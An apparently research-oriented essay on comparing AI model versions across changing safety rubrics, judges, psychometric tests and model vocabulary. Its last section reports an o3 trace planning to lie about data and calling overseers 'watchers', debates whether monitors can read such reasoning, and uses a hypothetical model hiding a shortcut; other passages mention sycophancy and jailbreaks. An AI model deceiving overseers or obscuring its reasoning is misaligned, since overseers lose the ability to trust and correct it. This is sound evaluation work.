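The margin of error should cover both stages of sampling, the 1,000 replies and the 100 that coders read twice. For the estimate of 20%, it is about 4 percentage points either way. The fall from 30% to 20% has a margin of about 5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. This calculation treats the two versions' replies as independent samples and the coders' labels as correct. The crosswalk estimate of 433 had a margin of about 34 replies either way, because its share of two thirds came from only 180 partial answers, but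 that whole range is still far above 200. A margin of error only accounts for chance in sampling, so an estimate can be off by more than its margin if the crosswalk no longer fits the model.

### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI made a similar change to its categories in 2025. It had trained earlier models to judge the request and either comply in full or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the new approach, used in GPT-5, which judges the reply instead. The model can answer directly, give general guidance without the dangerous details (a safe completion), or decline with a reason and some alternatives. In the final stage of training, the reward for each reply is a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, so a seriously unsafe reply gets no reward and a bare refusal gets little.

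*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on training models to explain their refusals and offer safer alternatives. An evaluator who sorts replies only into refusals and compliances will probably have trouble with other developers' models as well as OpenAI's.

OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* includes a technical question about igniting fireworks from a distance. The earlier model, o3, answered it in full. GPT-5 apologised and withheld the numbers, then pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers. A coder with only two labels would have to decide whether the apology or the offer of help mattered more.

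Yuan and colleagues' evaluation has no label that matches the old "refusal". An AI grader first decides whether a reply breaks OpenAI's policy. If it doesn't, the grader scores its helpfulness from 1 to 4. Hard refusals and off-topic replies get 1, general safety information gets 2, partial help or a concrete alternative gets 3, and a full answer gets 4. Replies that used to count as refusals could score 1, 2 or 3, and some that used to count as compliances also belong at 3. The grader also labels the prompt as benign, malicious or dual-use, meaning the information could serve either purpose.

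The meaning of "unsafe" changed at about the same time. OpenAI's earlier policy on illicit behaviour was based on whether the user wanted advice or instructions for wrongdoing, while the new one is based on whether the reply would make the harmful act materially easier. For example, a broad overview of how car thieves work is now acceptable. Safety rates from before and after this change would not be comparable even if everyone agreed on what a refusal was.

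Yuan and colleagues avoided the conversion problem by grading old and new models under the new rubric. Each model gave four replies to each of about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. But these two models differ in many ways besides their safety training, so the researchers also trained two smaller models that differed only in safety training. Of these, the safe-completion model did better on dual-use prompts and about equally well on the rest, except that it gave slightly more unsafe replies to malicious requests for illicit help.

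Helpfulness also rose by more than a full point on malicious prompts in the controlled pair. Some of that gain comes from the rubric. The refusal-trained model gave the hard refusals its training rewarded, and the rubric gives those the lowest possible mark. The result is good evidence of improvement only for readers who agree that an explained refusal is better than a bare one.

Human reviewers apparently agreed. Yuan and colleagues showed them pairs of replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without naming the models or providing OpenAI's policy. For the controlled pair of models, reviewers found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful 53% of the time and the other model's 30% of the time; the rest were ties. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the other model's.

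Scoring helpfulness only on safe replies can also mislead, because each version is then averaged over a different set of prompts. For example, an old version might answer 80 prompts safely, scoring 4 on each, and another 20 unsafely. The new version gives the same 80 answers and handles the other 20 safely, scoring 3 on each. Its average falls from 4.0 to 3.8, although no reply has become worse. A second average, over only the prompts that both versions answered safely, would be 4.0 for both.

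Another way to handle a change of measures is to run both the old and new tests on both generations of models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (August 2025) does this for disallowed content. It reports scores for the two new models and for the older o4-mini and GPT-4o on an older "standard" set of tests and a newer set, "Production Benchmarks", which has longer and less straightforward conversations. The new models were generally within a point or two of o4-mini on the old set and well ahead of it on most of the new one. Like double coding, this lets readers see how much of a difference comes from the choice of test.

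The main metric in OpenAI's later system cards is "not_unsafe", the share of replies that contain nothing OpenAI's policy disallows. A bare refusal and a safe completion both pass, so replacing one with the other doesn't change the score. The metric therefore can't show whether a model has started to withhold more from users.

In October 2025, OpenAI added tests for mental health and emotional reliance in an addendum to the GPT-5 system card, which compared the August and October versions of GPT-5 Instant. This gave later models two earlier versions to compare with. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported that GPT-5.1 Instant beat the August version in every category. It did slightly worse than the October version in four categories, including both new ones, a decline that the August comparison alone would not have shown.

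OpenAI was still using the same benchmark and metric for GPT-5.4 Thinking in 2026. It warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic, because it built the tests around cases that existing models handled badly. The tests may also make a new version look better than it is, since they target its predecessors' weaknesses rather than its own.

### New judges and new classifiers

Language models assign the labels in all these cards, so replacing the judge model can break a series even if the definitions stay the same. Differences in coding can also change ICD figures substantially. ICD-10 at first counted a road death as a motor vehicle accident only if the certificate mentioned a motor vehicle, and the comparability ratio was 0.8527. American officials then decided to count any vehicle accident on a highway or road, and the ratio rose to 0.9754. Errors in the coding software also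 explained part of the apparent drop in deaths from tuberculosis and viral hepatitis, and most of the drop in bacterial sepsis among newborns.

An evaluator should therefore treat a new judge, or an old judge with a new prompt, as a new coder. Both judges label the same stored replies, and the evaluator builds a crosswalk between them. Suppose the old judge calls 120 of an old version's 1,000 replies unsafe and the new judge calls 150 unsafe, with 110 in common. If the new version then scores 15% under the new judge, the rise from the published 12% is due entirely to the change of judge. Both judges should also label some of the new version's replies before the new judge replaces the old one, because they may disagree more about the new version's writing style. If a provider is about to withdraw the old judge, the evaluator has to collect these labels first.

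A crosswalk between judges shows how they differ but not which is right, so people should label some of the disputed replies. Human labels may follow a different standard from the AI judge's, however. Yuan and colleagues' human reviewers used their own idea of safety and the AI graders used OpenAI's policy, though both favoured the same models. Their agreement supports the ranking of the models, but it doesn't justify putting a human score of 90% in the same series as an AI judge's scores.

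If the judge stays the same and only its definitions change, an evaluator can use two measures from Lamaakal and colleagues' work on images: accuracy on cases whose correct label has changed, and accuracy on cases whose correct label has stayed the same. A judge that does well on the first and badly on the second has learned the new rule but applies it too widely.

Llama Guard, Meta's family of classifiers for harmful prompts and replies, has changed its categories and the classifier that applies them at the same time. The first release, in 2023, had six hazard categories, the second had eleven and the third had fourteen. The first list put violence and hate in one category and criminal planning in another. The second separated hate from violent crimes but also moved part of criminal planning into violent crimes, so the new categories were not simply subdivisions of the old ones. The third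 added elections and defamation, so a reply with false voting instructions could go from safe to unsafe even though the model that wrote it had not changed.

Meta's model card for Llama Guard 2 says that comparing classifiers is not straightforward, because each follows its own policy and should do better on test data labelled under that policy. An evaluator who upgrades from one release of a classifier to the next should run both on the same replies. To separate the effect of the new categories from that of the new classifier, the evaluator can also run the new release with the old categories in its prompt. The new release may apply the old categories less well than its own, so people should check some of the labels.

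### One scheme for every version

An evaluator can avoid conversion by applying one scheme to every version. Anthropic's July 2026 study *Claude's values across models and languages* did this for the values that three of its models express, such as honesty or warmth. The study used 309,815 conversations on subjective tasks, divided equally among Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and among 20 languages. A Claude model marked each of 339 values as present or absent in every conversation.

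The researchers reduced the 339 labels to four axes, based on which values tend to appear together, and controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. One axis runs from deference (accommodating what the user wants) to caution. Opus 4.6 leaned 0.09 standard deviations towards deference, and Opus 4.7 leaned 0.24 towards caution. That gap of 0.33 is small compared with the variation between conversations. If each model's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of about 1, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Opus 4.6 one about 59% of the time. Opus 4.7 also leaned towards explaining in depth, while Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards warmth. Anthropic says these findings match what users and staff had said about the models.

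The same labeller applied the same labels to conversations from all three models, so a change in definitions or labeller can't explain the differences. But The Decoder reports that the labeller was Sonnet 4.6, one of the models under study, and that Anthropic tested for language bias without fully ruling it out. If Sonnet 4.6 recognises warmth more readily in its own writing style than in Opus 4.7's, using it for every model does not remove that bias. Having a different model, or people, label some conversations from each version would be a useful check.

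A fixed scheme also misses behaviour that it has no label for. Anthropic's researchers produced the 339 values by grouping similar ones by hand from a list of 3,307, which *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) drew from the replies of Claude 3 and 3.5 models. A value that first appeared in Opus 4.7 might therefore have no label. If a new version started protecting other AI systems from criticism, for example, the labeller might mark nothing, or it might mark "loyalty", and the count for loyalty would rise as if the model had become more loyal to its users.

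To find values that the existing labels miss, an evaluator can take a sample of replies from each new version and have people or a model describe the values in it without a list, as Huang and colleagues did for the earlier models. This is more reliable than counting the replies that receive no label, because a reply can express a new value along with a dozen familiar ones. If a description that fits none of the labels keeps coming up, the evaluator can add a label and apply it to stored conversations from the old versions too. The counts for the other 339 values can stay as they were, provided the labeller judges each value separately.

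The four axes capture only about 15% of the variation that remains after the controls, so two versions could have the same position on all four and still differ in many of the values behind them. Recalculating the axes with a new version's conversations would change what they measure. To continue the series, the evaluator should place the new version on the old axes, then calculate new axes separately to check for new patterns.

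## Testing whether the same questions still measure the same thing

A test question can start to measure something else even when an evaluator labels both versions' replies by the same standard. Suppose a new version solves more problems in a reasoning test. It may reason better, or its training data may have included the problems and their answers. The labels are accurate in either case, so checking them won't show which explanation is right.

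Psychologists have the same difficulty when they give one questionnaire to two groups of people, such as speakers of two languages. They want the questionnaire to have *measurement invariance*, which means that respondents with the same level of a property have the same distribution of answers, whatever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the definition that the psychologist William Meredith published in 1993:

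F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X stands for the answers, ξ for the property, g for the group and F for the distribution of the answers. If the property is honesty and we already know how honest a respondent is, then also learning its group should not help us predict its answers. Sühr and colleagues use the definition mainly to argue against giving human personality tests to language models, but they also apply it to comparisons between models.

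### What each level of invariance permits

Psychologists usually test for invariance with a simple model of how a respondent answers question i:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

The loading λᵢ is how much the answer rises when the property rises by one unit. The intercept αᵢ is the expected answer when the property is zero, and εᵢ is noise. In an invented example, a model rates its agreement with "I would tell a user about my mistake even if they had missed it" from 1 to 5. If the intercept is 1, the loading is 0.5 and the model's honesty is 4, the expected answer is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.

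*Configural* invariance requires only that the same questions go together in both groups. On its own, it lets an evaluator report that the test has the same structure for both versions, but not compare any scores. Without it, even identical scores can be misleading. Personality tests often include reversed questions, so that agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers the extraversion score. On a scale of 1 to 5, a moderately extraverted respondent might answer 3 to both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", which averages 3. A version that answers 4 to everything also averages 3, because its second answer is reversed to 2, but its answers have nothing to do with extraversion. Sühr and colleagues point out that instruction-tuned models have shown this pattern.

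*Metric* invariance also requires the loadings to be equal. A unit of honesty then has the same size in both versions, as a degree has in Celsius and in Kelvin, so the evaluator can compare differences. For example, the evaluator can test whether a stricter system prompt raises honesty more in the new version than in the old one. The averages are still not comparable, because the two scales may have different zero points.

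*Scalar* invariance requires the intercepts to be equal too, and the evaluator can compare averages only if it holds. If fine-tuning has taught the new version to pick higher numbers, the intercept in the example might rise from 1 to 1.5, which would raise the answer from 3 to 3.5 with honesty still at 4. Most claims about new versions, such as "it refuses less", are about averages, so they need scalar invariance. Meredith's definition is stricter and also requires the noise to have the same distribution in both groups.

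### One question that drifts

Invariance can fail on a single question. A question shows *differential item functioning* when respondents from different groups have different chances of giving a certain answer despite equal standing on the construct. The comparison has to be between equally able respondents, because a group that does better on the whole test may also do better on the question without any such effect.

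The standard check is the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio, which Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel devised in 1959 for studies of disease. Suppose that 200 models take a reasoning test of 40 questions. Half of them came out before the test went online and half came out afterwards, and the evaluator suspects that one question has leaked into the later models' training data. The evaluator sorts the models by their scores on the other 39 questions and counts how many got the suspect question right. (The numbers are invented.)

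| Score on the other 39 | Newer, right | Newer, wrong | Older, right | Older, wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 | 15 | 20 | 40 | 90 |
| High | 60 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 110 |

Overall, 75 of the 100 newer models and 50 of the 100 older ones got the question right. The newer models' odds of success are therefore 75 to 25, three times the older models' 50 to 50. But more of the newer models have high scores on the rest of the test, which explains some of the gap. The Mantel-Haenszel method compares newer with older models inside each band and then combines the bands:

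odds ratio = Σ (newer right × older wrong / total) / Σ (newer wrong × older right / total)

= (15 × 40 / 90 + 60 × 10 / 110) / (15 × 20 / 90 + 10 × 30 / 110)

= 12.12 / 6.06 = 2.0

A question that works the same way in both groups has an odds ratio of about 1. Here the newer models have twice the odds of a correct answer as older models with similar scores, so the question has probably become easier for some reason other than general ability. The evidence is weak even with 200 models, since the 95% confidence interval runs from just over 1 to about 3.9. Two score bands are also too few, because models in the same broad band can still differ in ability.

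The method uses the other 39 questions to match models of equal ability. If most of those also leaked, the newer models' scores on them are inflated, and the evaluator will match newer models with older ones that are more capable. The suspect question would then look normal. The method can find a bad question only if most of the others are good.

### One version is one respondent

Every method so far has a problem when an evaluator compares two versions, because there are only two respondents. A question's loading is the covariance of its answers with the property being measured, divided by the variance of that property. If the property is honesty, each version has only one level of it, so the variance within a version is zero and the loading is undefined.

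In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, treating each model as one individual. They left out factor analysis, the usual way of estimating loadings, because it needs a proper sample of individuals and it is unclear how to construct one from language models. Other researchers have tried several substitutes for such a sample.

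The easiest substitute is to ask one version the same questions many times. This shows how much its answers vary by chance, which is usually little. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires in Chinese and English, five times in each language. Runs of the same model differed much less than runs of different models. Repeated samples can therefore support the claim that two versions' answers differ by more than chance.

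Repeated runs of one model can't show what the questions measure. If the model gets each question in a fresh session, chance affects each answer separately, so the answers don't vary together in a way that could be used to estimate loadings (how strongly each question reflects an underlying trait). If the model gets the whole questionnaire in one session, its answers may vary together, but perhaps only because earlier answers influence later ones to be consistent with them.

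Many tests show hardly any variation to study. For *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, the pseudonymous developer NinjaHawk (2026) put 2,336 questions to Claude Opus 5.5 four times each. The model was always right or always wrong on about 97% of them. The developer kept 78 questions that it sometimes missed and put them to the same model every day. Accuracy was 58.4% over the first ten days, 59.2% over the next ten and 57.1% over the ten after that. Both later figures differed from the first by less than the standard error of the difference, 1.8 percentage points.

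That panel suits its purpose of detecting whether one model changes after release. If it were used to compare that model with a successor, it would have the same bias as OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, because Opus 5.5 answered about 93% of all the questions correctly on its first attempt but only 58% of those in the panel.

Changing the prompt is another substitute for a population of respondents. Jung and colleagues reworded the questions, reversed the order of the answer options, and replaced "Your answer:" with "Your answer?". Most models were acceptably consistent under small changes of wording, but consistency dropped a great deal when the options were reversed, especially for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. If only one of two versions shows this drop, its score partly reflects a preference for certain positions on the list, so the two versions' averages aren't comparable. Changing the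 prompt helps to find faulty questions, but the answers still come from one respondent rather than a population.

An evaluator can get a sample of sorts by asking one version of a model to answer as a hundred different people. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, did this with "digital twins", models that receive a real person's earlier survey answers and other details and then answer new questions as that person would. They tested whether the twins' answers to personality questions had the same structure as the people's, using a method that groups questions by how strongly the answers to them are associated.

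In one of the two parts of this study, configural invariance held in some cases. Gemma-4-31B-it reproduced the five expected personality traits however much information it had about the person, while Qwen 3.5 Plus fully matched the human structure in only one condition. No comparison between people and twins in that part reached metric invariance. More than half of the questions had significantly different loadings, often stronger in the twins, which suggests that the twins' answers fit together more neatly than real people's do. Zhang and Ma also compared the models with one another and found that their structures agreed better when the prompts contained more detail about the person.

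Another of their studies, on decision-making, included two releases of one model, DeepSeek V3-0324 and V3.1. The twins predicted people's answers with accuracies of 72.0% and 71.9%, and both releases reproduced 7 of 16 known psychological effects. But two versions with nearly identical totals can still differ several-fold on one question. When asked whether to accept a vaccine, the twins refused in 1.3% of cases with the earlier release and 9.4% with the later one, while roughly 45% of people did.

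Even a perfect result with personas would show only that two versions portray human differences in the same way. That is useful for simulating survey respondents, but it would not show that a question about honesty measures the version's own honesty, since the prompt changes the persona while the version stays the same. The prompt may also change more than the evaluator intended. Zhang and Ma warn that describing someone as 65 years old can bring in assumptions about retirement, health and income.

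The last substitute is a large collection of models, as in the Mantel-Haenszel example. The models differ in real ways, and their answers can show how hard a question is for models in general. A collection of models works less well than a sample of people because many open models are fine-tuned copies of a few others, so a hundred models may contain far fewer than a hundred independent cases. Models in one developer's family can still differ from each other. Shao and colleagues found nearly overlapping profiles for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but clearly different ones for Gemini 2.5 Flash and its smaller variant, Flash-Lite. Flash also gave no valid answer to 16.8% of questions and Flash-Lite to 1.9%, so their average scores covered different sets of questions.

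### Linking through anchor items

With a large collection of models, an evaluator can use item response theory, which estimates the ability of each respondent and the difficulty of each question together. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, compare three forms of it. The simplest, the Rasch model, gives a respondent with ability θ the following chance of answering a question of difficulty b correctly:

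P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

If ability (θ) equals difficulty (b), the chance of a correct answer is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and to 88% when it is two units above. A second form of the model multiplies θ − b by the question's discrimination, which measures how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker respondents. The third form keeps this and adds a guessing parameter, the chance that a very weak respondent answers correctly.

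In all of them, only the gap between ability and difficulty matters. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change any predictions, so the scale has no fixed zero. Two analyses, one of older models and one of newer models, may therefore use different zeros. To link them, an evaluator chooses anchor items, which are questions assumed to be equally difficult for both groups, and shifts one scale until the anchors' average difficulty is the same on both. For example, if the anchors have an average difficulty of 0.2 in the older models' analysis and −0.5 in the newer models', the evaluator adds 0.7 to every ability and difficulty in the newer analysis. A new version with an ability of 0.4 moves to 1.1, which puts it ahead of an old version at 0.6 instead of behind it.

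Dhar and colleagues used anchors to compare languages rather than versions. They gave 102 models the same 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages and analysed each language separately. Under the Rasch model, the simplest of their three statistical models, the problems' difficulty rankings agreed fairly well across languages, with a concordance of 0.54 (1 means identical rankings). Under the fullest model, the concordance was 0.41 for guessing and only 0.18 for discrimination. If the same pattern holds across versions, the Rasch model is the safest of the three for linking them.

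The standard deviation of a problem's difficulty rank across languages ranged from under 3 places for the most stable problem to about 92 for the least stable. Dhar and colleagues then tested for differential item functioning. They used the quarter of the problems with the steadiest ranks as anchors to align the scales, then tested each of the other problems for a shift in difficulty that remained after alignment. This avoided the usual assumption that the groups are equally able, which here would mean that the models were as good at mathematics in Swahili as in English. They concluded that the instability came from particular problems and did not affect a whole language.

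Choosing anchors this way cannot detect a change that makes every problem harder by the same amount. If translation into Swahili did that, the problems would keep the same difficulty ranks, and the analysis would attribute the drop in scores to the models' ability in Swahili. That may be a reasonable way to describe a language, but an evaluator comparing two versions of a model wants to know whether the change is in ability or in the questions.

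### Three drifted questions or seven

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator runs ten reasoning problems on two versions of a model, hundreds of times per problem. The old version solves each problem 50% of the time. The new one solves seven of them 73% of the time and the other three still 50% of the time. The Rasch model allows two explanations of these results, and the table shows the changes each would require.

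| | Change in ability | Change in difficulty, seven problems | Change in difficulty, three problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better model | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Unchanged model | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Either the model has improved by one unit and three of the problems have become harder by enough to cancel the gain, or it has not improved and the other seven have become easier. Both explanations predict success rates of exactly 73% on the seven problems and 50% on the three, so running the same ten problems another million times would not help to choose between them. The results would also fit a rise of 0.4 in ability if all ten problems had drifted in difficulty.

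The problems may even have measured two abilities from the start. Perhaps seven test algebra and three test geometry, and the new version has improved only at algebra. In that case no problem has drifted, and the mistake was combining the results in one score. Sühr and colleagues raise a similar worry about MMLU, a popular test of knowledge, which has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A version that gained 5 percentage points in law and lost 15 in chemistry would still score about 2 points higher on the two subjects combined.

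Most people would prefer the first explanation, in which only three problems drifted. This preference resembles Davidson's principle of charity, except that the evaluator holds the difficulty of most questions steady, rather than a speaker's beliefs. Both the evaluator and Davidson's interpreter need some such assumption to begin, and both prefer the reading with the fewest exceptions to it.

Davidson's principle of charity is easier to justify than the assumption that most questions in a test still measure the same thing. According to Davidson, we cannot understand a speaker at all unless we take most of what she believes to be true. But most of the questions in a test could drift. Seven problems from the same website, for example, could easily enter the training data together, and the majority would then be the wrong anchors. An evaluator should therefore choose the anchors before seeing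 the results, and for reasons other than their number, such as never having published them. Otherwise a developer could choose the seven problems as anchors and announce a gain of one unit, while a critic could choose the three and announce no gain.

Evidence from outside the ten problems can help distinguish a leak from a better model. An evaluator who suspects a leak can change the names and numbers in the seven problems. If the new version had memorised the answers, its success rate should fall back towards 50%. The evaluator can also write new problems that could not have been in any training data. If the new version beats the old one on these by about one unit, there is much stronger evidence that it is the better model.

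The evaluator also needs to check the three unchanged problems. Perhaps their answers are large numbers, and the new version writes "1,200" but the scoring program accepts only "1200". If the success rate on them rises to 73% once the program ignores commas, the evaluator has found the reason for the drift and no longer needs the rival explanation.

Fresh problems don't rule out every kind of drift. If the developer trained the new version on thousands of short school problems, it may do better on new ones too, without reasoning any better about a contract or a broken engine. Whether that counts as better reasoning depends on what the evaluator meant by the term. The evaluator can find out how far the gain extends by testing the model on other kinds of work.

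Checking questionnaire scores against other behaviour is even more important for attitudes and biases. Jung and colleagues compared models' questionnaire scores with the reference letters they wrote for men and women and the neighbourhoods they recommended to Black and white users. The scores for sexism and racism did not predict these behaviours, and some of the correlations were negative. So if a new version scores lower on a sexism questionnaire, an evaluator can't assume that it writes fairer letters, even if every question works the same way in both versions.

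### Published findings that expire

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models that eight developers had released between July 2024 and September 2026. In one of the original studies, Walters and Wilder (2023) asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, for short literature reviews and found that 55% of its citations were fake. Recent models such as GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented citations in response to the same prompts.

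For each finding, Queen and Zou fitted a trend line to the effect across the models' release dates and read off its value at the end of September 2026. They express this as a relative effect size, where 1 means the effect is as strong as in the original paper and 0 means it is gone. A finding has "expired" if a fifth or less of the effect remains. If we measure the citation effect simply as the share of fake citations, it would expire once that share fell to 11%.

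| Verdict | Findings | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% | Miscounting letters, inventing citations, giving up correct answers when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% | Jailbreaks, some social biases, AI judges' preference for longer answers |
| Persists | 8 | 16% | Mostly preferences and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | AI judges' preference for their own writing, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven "random" numbers |

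UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which relays a report in Nature, states that a finding lasts about 16 months on average and that the study has not been peer reviewed. The two researchers put it online themselves, and Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, comments that months of review would probably have left the results out of date.

The verdicts describe a trend across many developers' models, so they don't establish what happened between any two versions. A finding can expire while some individual models still show it strongly. The relative effect also depends on the size of the original effect. Researchers tend to publish and cite striking results, and luck inflates some of these. A rerun would then give a relative effect below 1 even if the models had not changed. Queen and Zou's method includes reproduction checks, which matter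 a good deal for findings from 2023 because the oldest model in the panel dates from July 2024.

Even if the fall is real, it could mean either that newer models have lost the tendency or that the old prompt no longer brings it out. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that slightly different prompts would bring back the abilities GPT-4 seemed to have lost in 2023, and an unwanted tendency might come back the same way.

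This is more likely for some findings than for others. The citation test consists of giving the model an ordinary request for a literature review and looking up the works it cites. If the model no longer cites fake works, users who ask for literature reviews benefit, whatever the cause. A separate test would be needed to show that the model doesn't invent legal cases or quotations either.

The finding about correct answers is harder to interpret. If the original test challenged the model with a stock phrase such as "Are you sure?", developers may have trained newer models to resist that phrase. An evaluator could compare it with less familiar kinds of pressure, such as a user who claims to be a professor or who brings up the same doubt five messages later. If the model keeps its correct answers under all of these, it probably has become less willing to give them up. But if it resists only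 the stock phrase, the question no longer measures the same thing, and the model may be about as willing to give up a correct answer as before. Queen and Zou also found that praise that follows the user's preference, another way of giving in to users, became stronger over the same period, which is a reason for caution.

The comparison also needs the old version's response to the new kinds of pressure, and it may be too late to get it. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports tests run on fifteen models between 30 May and 11 June 2026. On 17 August, ten of those models could no longer be reached. Much of the analysis could still be repeated from 293 saved raw outputs, but the missing models could not be asked new questions. An evaluator who wants anchor items for a later comparison has to run them on the current version before its provider withdraws it, using several wordings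 of each question, and keep the full replies as well as the scores.

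## Interpreting words a new version uses in new ways

A saved reply is useful in a later comparison only if people can still understand it, and new versions sometimes use familiar words in unfamiliar ways. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* quotes a reasoning trace in which OpenAI's o3 decides to lie about scientific data. One line reads "We can glean disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Before comparing how often o3 and a later model plan to deceive people, an evaluator has to work out what, if anything, lines like this mean.

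### The vocabulary of o3

The trace comes from a study that Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research published with OpenAI in September 2025. Apollo Research tests AI models for deception. The researchers gave o3 tasks in which it could secretly break a rule, then read its reasoning for signs of intent. In its reasoning, "watchers" often meant the humans overseeing the model, but the meanings of "illusions" and "overshadow" changed from one passage to another.

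The researchers measured how unusual these words were by comparing their rates in the traces with their rates in web text from around 2017. "Overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in the traces. At that ratio, a word used once per million words of web text would be about one in every 17 words of a trace. The odd words were even more common in o3's reasoning about GPQA, a set of hard science questions, so they were not limited to the subject of deception. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, cite the study as evidence that o3's hard-to-read terms became more frequent during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

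The researchers inferred what the model's words meant by reading them in context, much as Quine's translator does, and they often disagreed. They usually printed randomly chosen passages alongside the striking ones.

Some of the words sound sinister, but other researchers have since argued that they may have ordinary uses. One suggested that "illusion" refers to a mistake earlier in the same trace. A member of the study's team replied that the uses vary too much for any single reading, but said the team had never claimed anything sinister was going on. The two also disagreed about whether an older model, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could monitor these traces. The first researcher expected it to catch clear cases of sabotage, while the team member doubted that it could tell a model planning sabotage from one only thinking about sabotage, as a model doing safety research would have to.

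Frequency figures can't settle this, because they show only that o3 overuses a word. But an evaluator can check the suggestion about "illusion". If it is right, the word should appear after mistakes and rarely elsewhere.

### Style, meaning and idle text

An unfamiliar phrase may be a new way of saying something familiar. Some users call the jargon of Anthropic's Claude models "Claudish", and ProgramAsWeights' *English ↔ Claudish translator* converts between it and plain English. For example, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" means "Only owners can merge." *Claudialect* (Jadhav, 2026) reports one user's count of the phrase "load-bearing", which rose from 0.5 uses per 10,000 words in Claude Opus 4.6 to 12.0 in Opus 4.7. One user's count is weak evidence for the exact size of the increase, though many other users complained about the phrase too. A change of style like this has little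 effect on a comparison unless the scoring program searches for particular words.

A change of meaning is more serious. In July 2025, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, asked a user whether to delete some code. The user typed "Yes please", and Claude Code replied, "You're absolutely right!" An instruction can't be right or wrong, so Jadhav concludes that the phrase had stopped expressing agreement and become filler. An evaluator who counted it as agreement would overestimate how much that version flattered its users. The score would then improve when a later version dropped the phrase, even if that version gave in to users just as often.

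Some text may also have no effect on what the model does next. The repeated "disclaim" in o3's trace could be an example. According to a member of the study's team, the extreme repetition appeared almost entirely after safety training, while new terms with shifting meanings were already present before it. If so, the same trace can contain both words whose meanings have changed and text that has no effect, and the two have different causes.

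If an evaluator can edit a trace and have the model continue from the edited text, they can tell these cases apart by replacing the odd word. The table shows whether the model's later behaviour should change in each case.

| Replacement | Changed style | Changed meaning | Idle text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word's ordinary meaning, in plain words | No | Yes | No |
| The proposed new meaning | Not needed | No | No |
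| An unrelated word | Yes | Yes | No |

### Testing a gloss

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often two versions mention in their reasoning that someone will check their work. The old version writes "the grader", but the new one often writes "watchers". Before putting the two counts in the same series, the evaluator needs a short definition (a gloss) of "watchers" as the new version uses it, and evidence that the gloss is right.

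1. *Find the overused words.* The evaluator runs both versions on the same prompts and counts every word per million words rather than per million tokens, since the tokenizers may differ. "Watchers" appears 300 times per million words in the new version and twice in the old one. It helps to count the traces that contain the word as well, because a single trace stuck in a loop can supply hundreds of uses. A comparison with human text will catch words that both versions overuse.

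2. *Collect contexts.* The evaluator draws 200 uses at random, each with its surrounding paragraph, and sets 100 of them aside unread. Choosing the most striking passages would favour a striking gloss.

3. *Propose a gloss.* Two people read the other 100 passages separately, and each writes a definition specific enough to be wrong. One writes "the humans overseeing the model" and the other "whatever will check the answer, whether a person or a program". Both fit nearly every passage.

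4. *Predict new uses.* The evaluator writes prompts on which the two glosses disagree. One prompt might explain that a program will mark the answer and that no person will ever read it. If "watchers" means human overseers, it should become rare. If it means anything that checks the answer, it should be about as common as before. The evaluator can also use the 100 unread passages, mixed with passages about other people, by blanking out the noun in each and asking a reader who knows only the gloss which blanks should be "watchers".

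5. *Substitute the gloss.* In some traces, the new version takes a shortcut, mentions "watchers", and then has to decide whether to admit the shortcut. The evaluator cuts these traces just after the word and has the model continue 400 times. It admits the shortcut in 70% of the continuations. With "whoever checks this" in place of "watchers" the figure is 68%, with "viewers" it is 45%, and with "curtains" it is 44%. The margin of error for a difference between two of these figures is under 7 percentage points, so the gloss preserves the behaviour and the ordinary meaning doesn't.

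If "curtains" had also given 70%, the word being interpreted would have had no effect in these traces, and the evaluator would have learned nothing about its meaning from the test. The last step also requires editing traces, which most outsiders can't read in full, but they can still do the first four steps on visible answers.

*Analyzing Semantic Change through Lexical Replacements* (2024) describes a kind of substitution that takes less work but requires access to the model's weights. The method puts the replacement in the original sentence and measures how far the model's embedding of it is from its embedding of the original word in the same place. Random replacements give the largest distances. If "overseers" is much closer to "watchers" than "viewers" is across many sentences, that supports the gloss, but it doesn't show that the word affects what the model does next.

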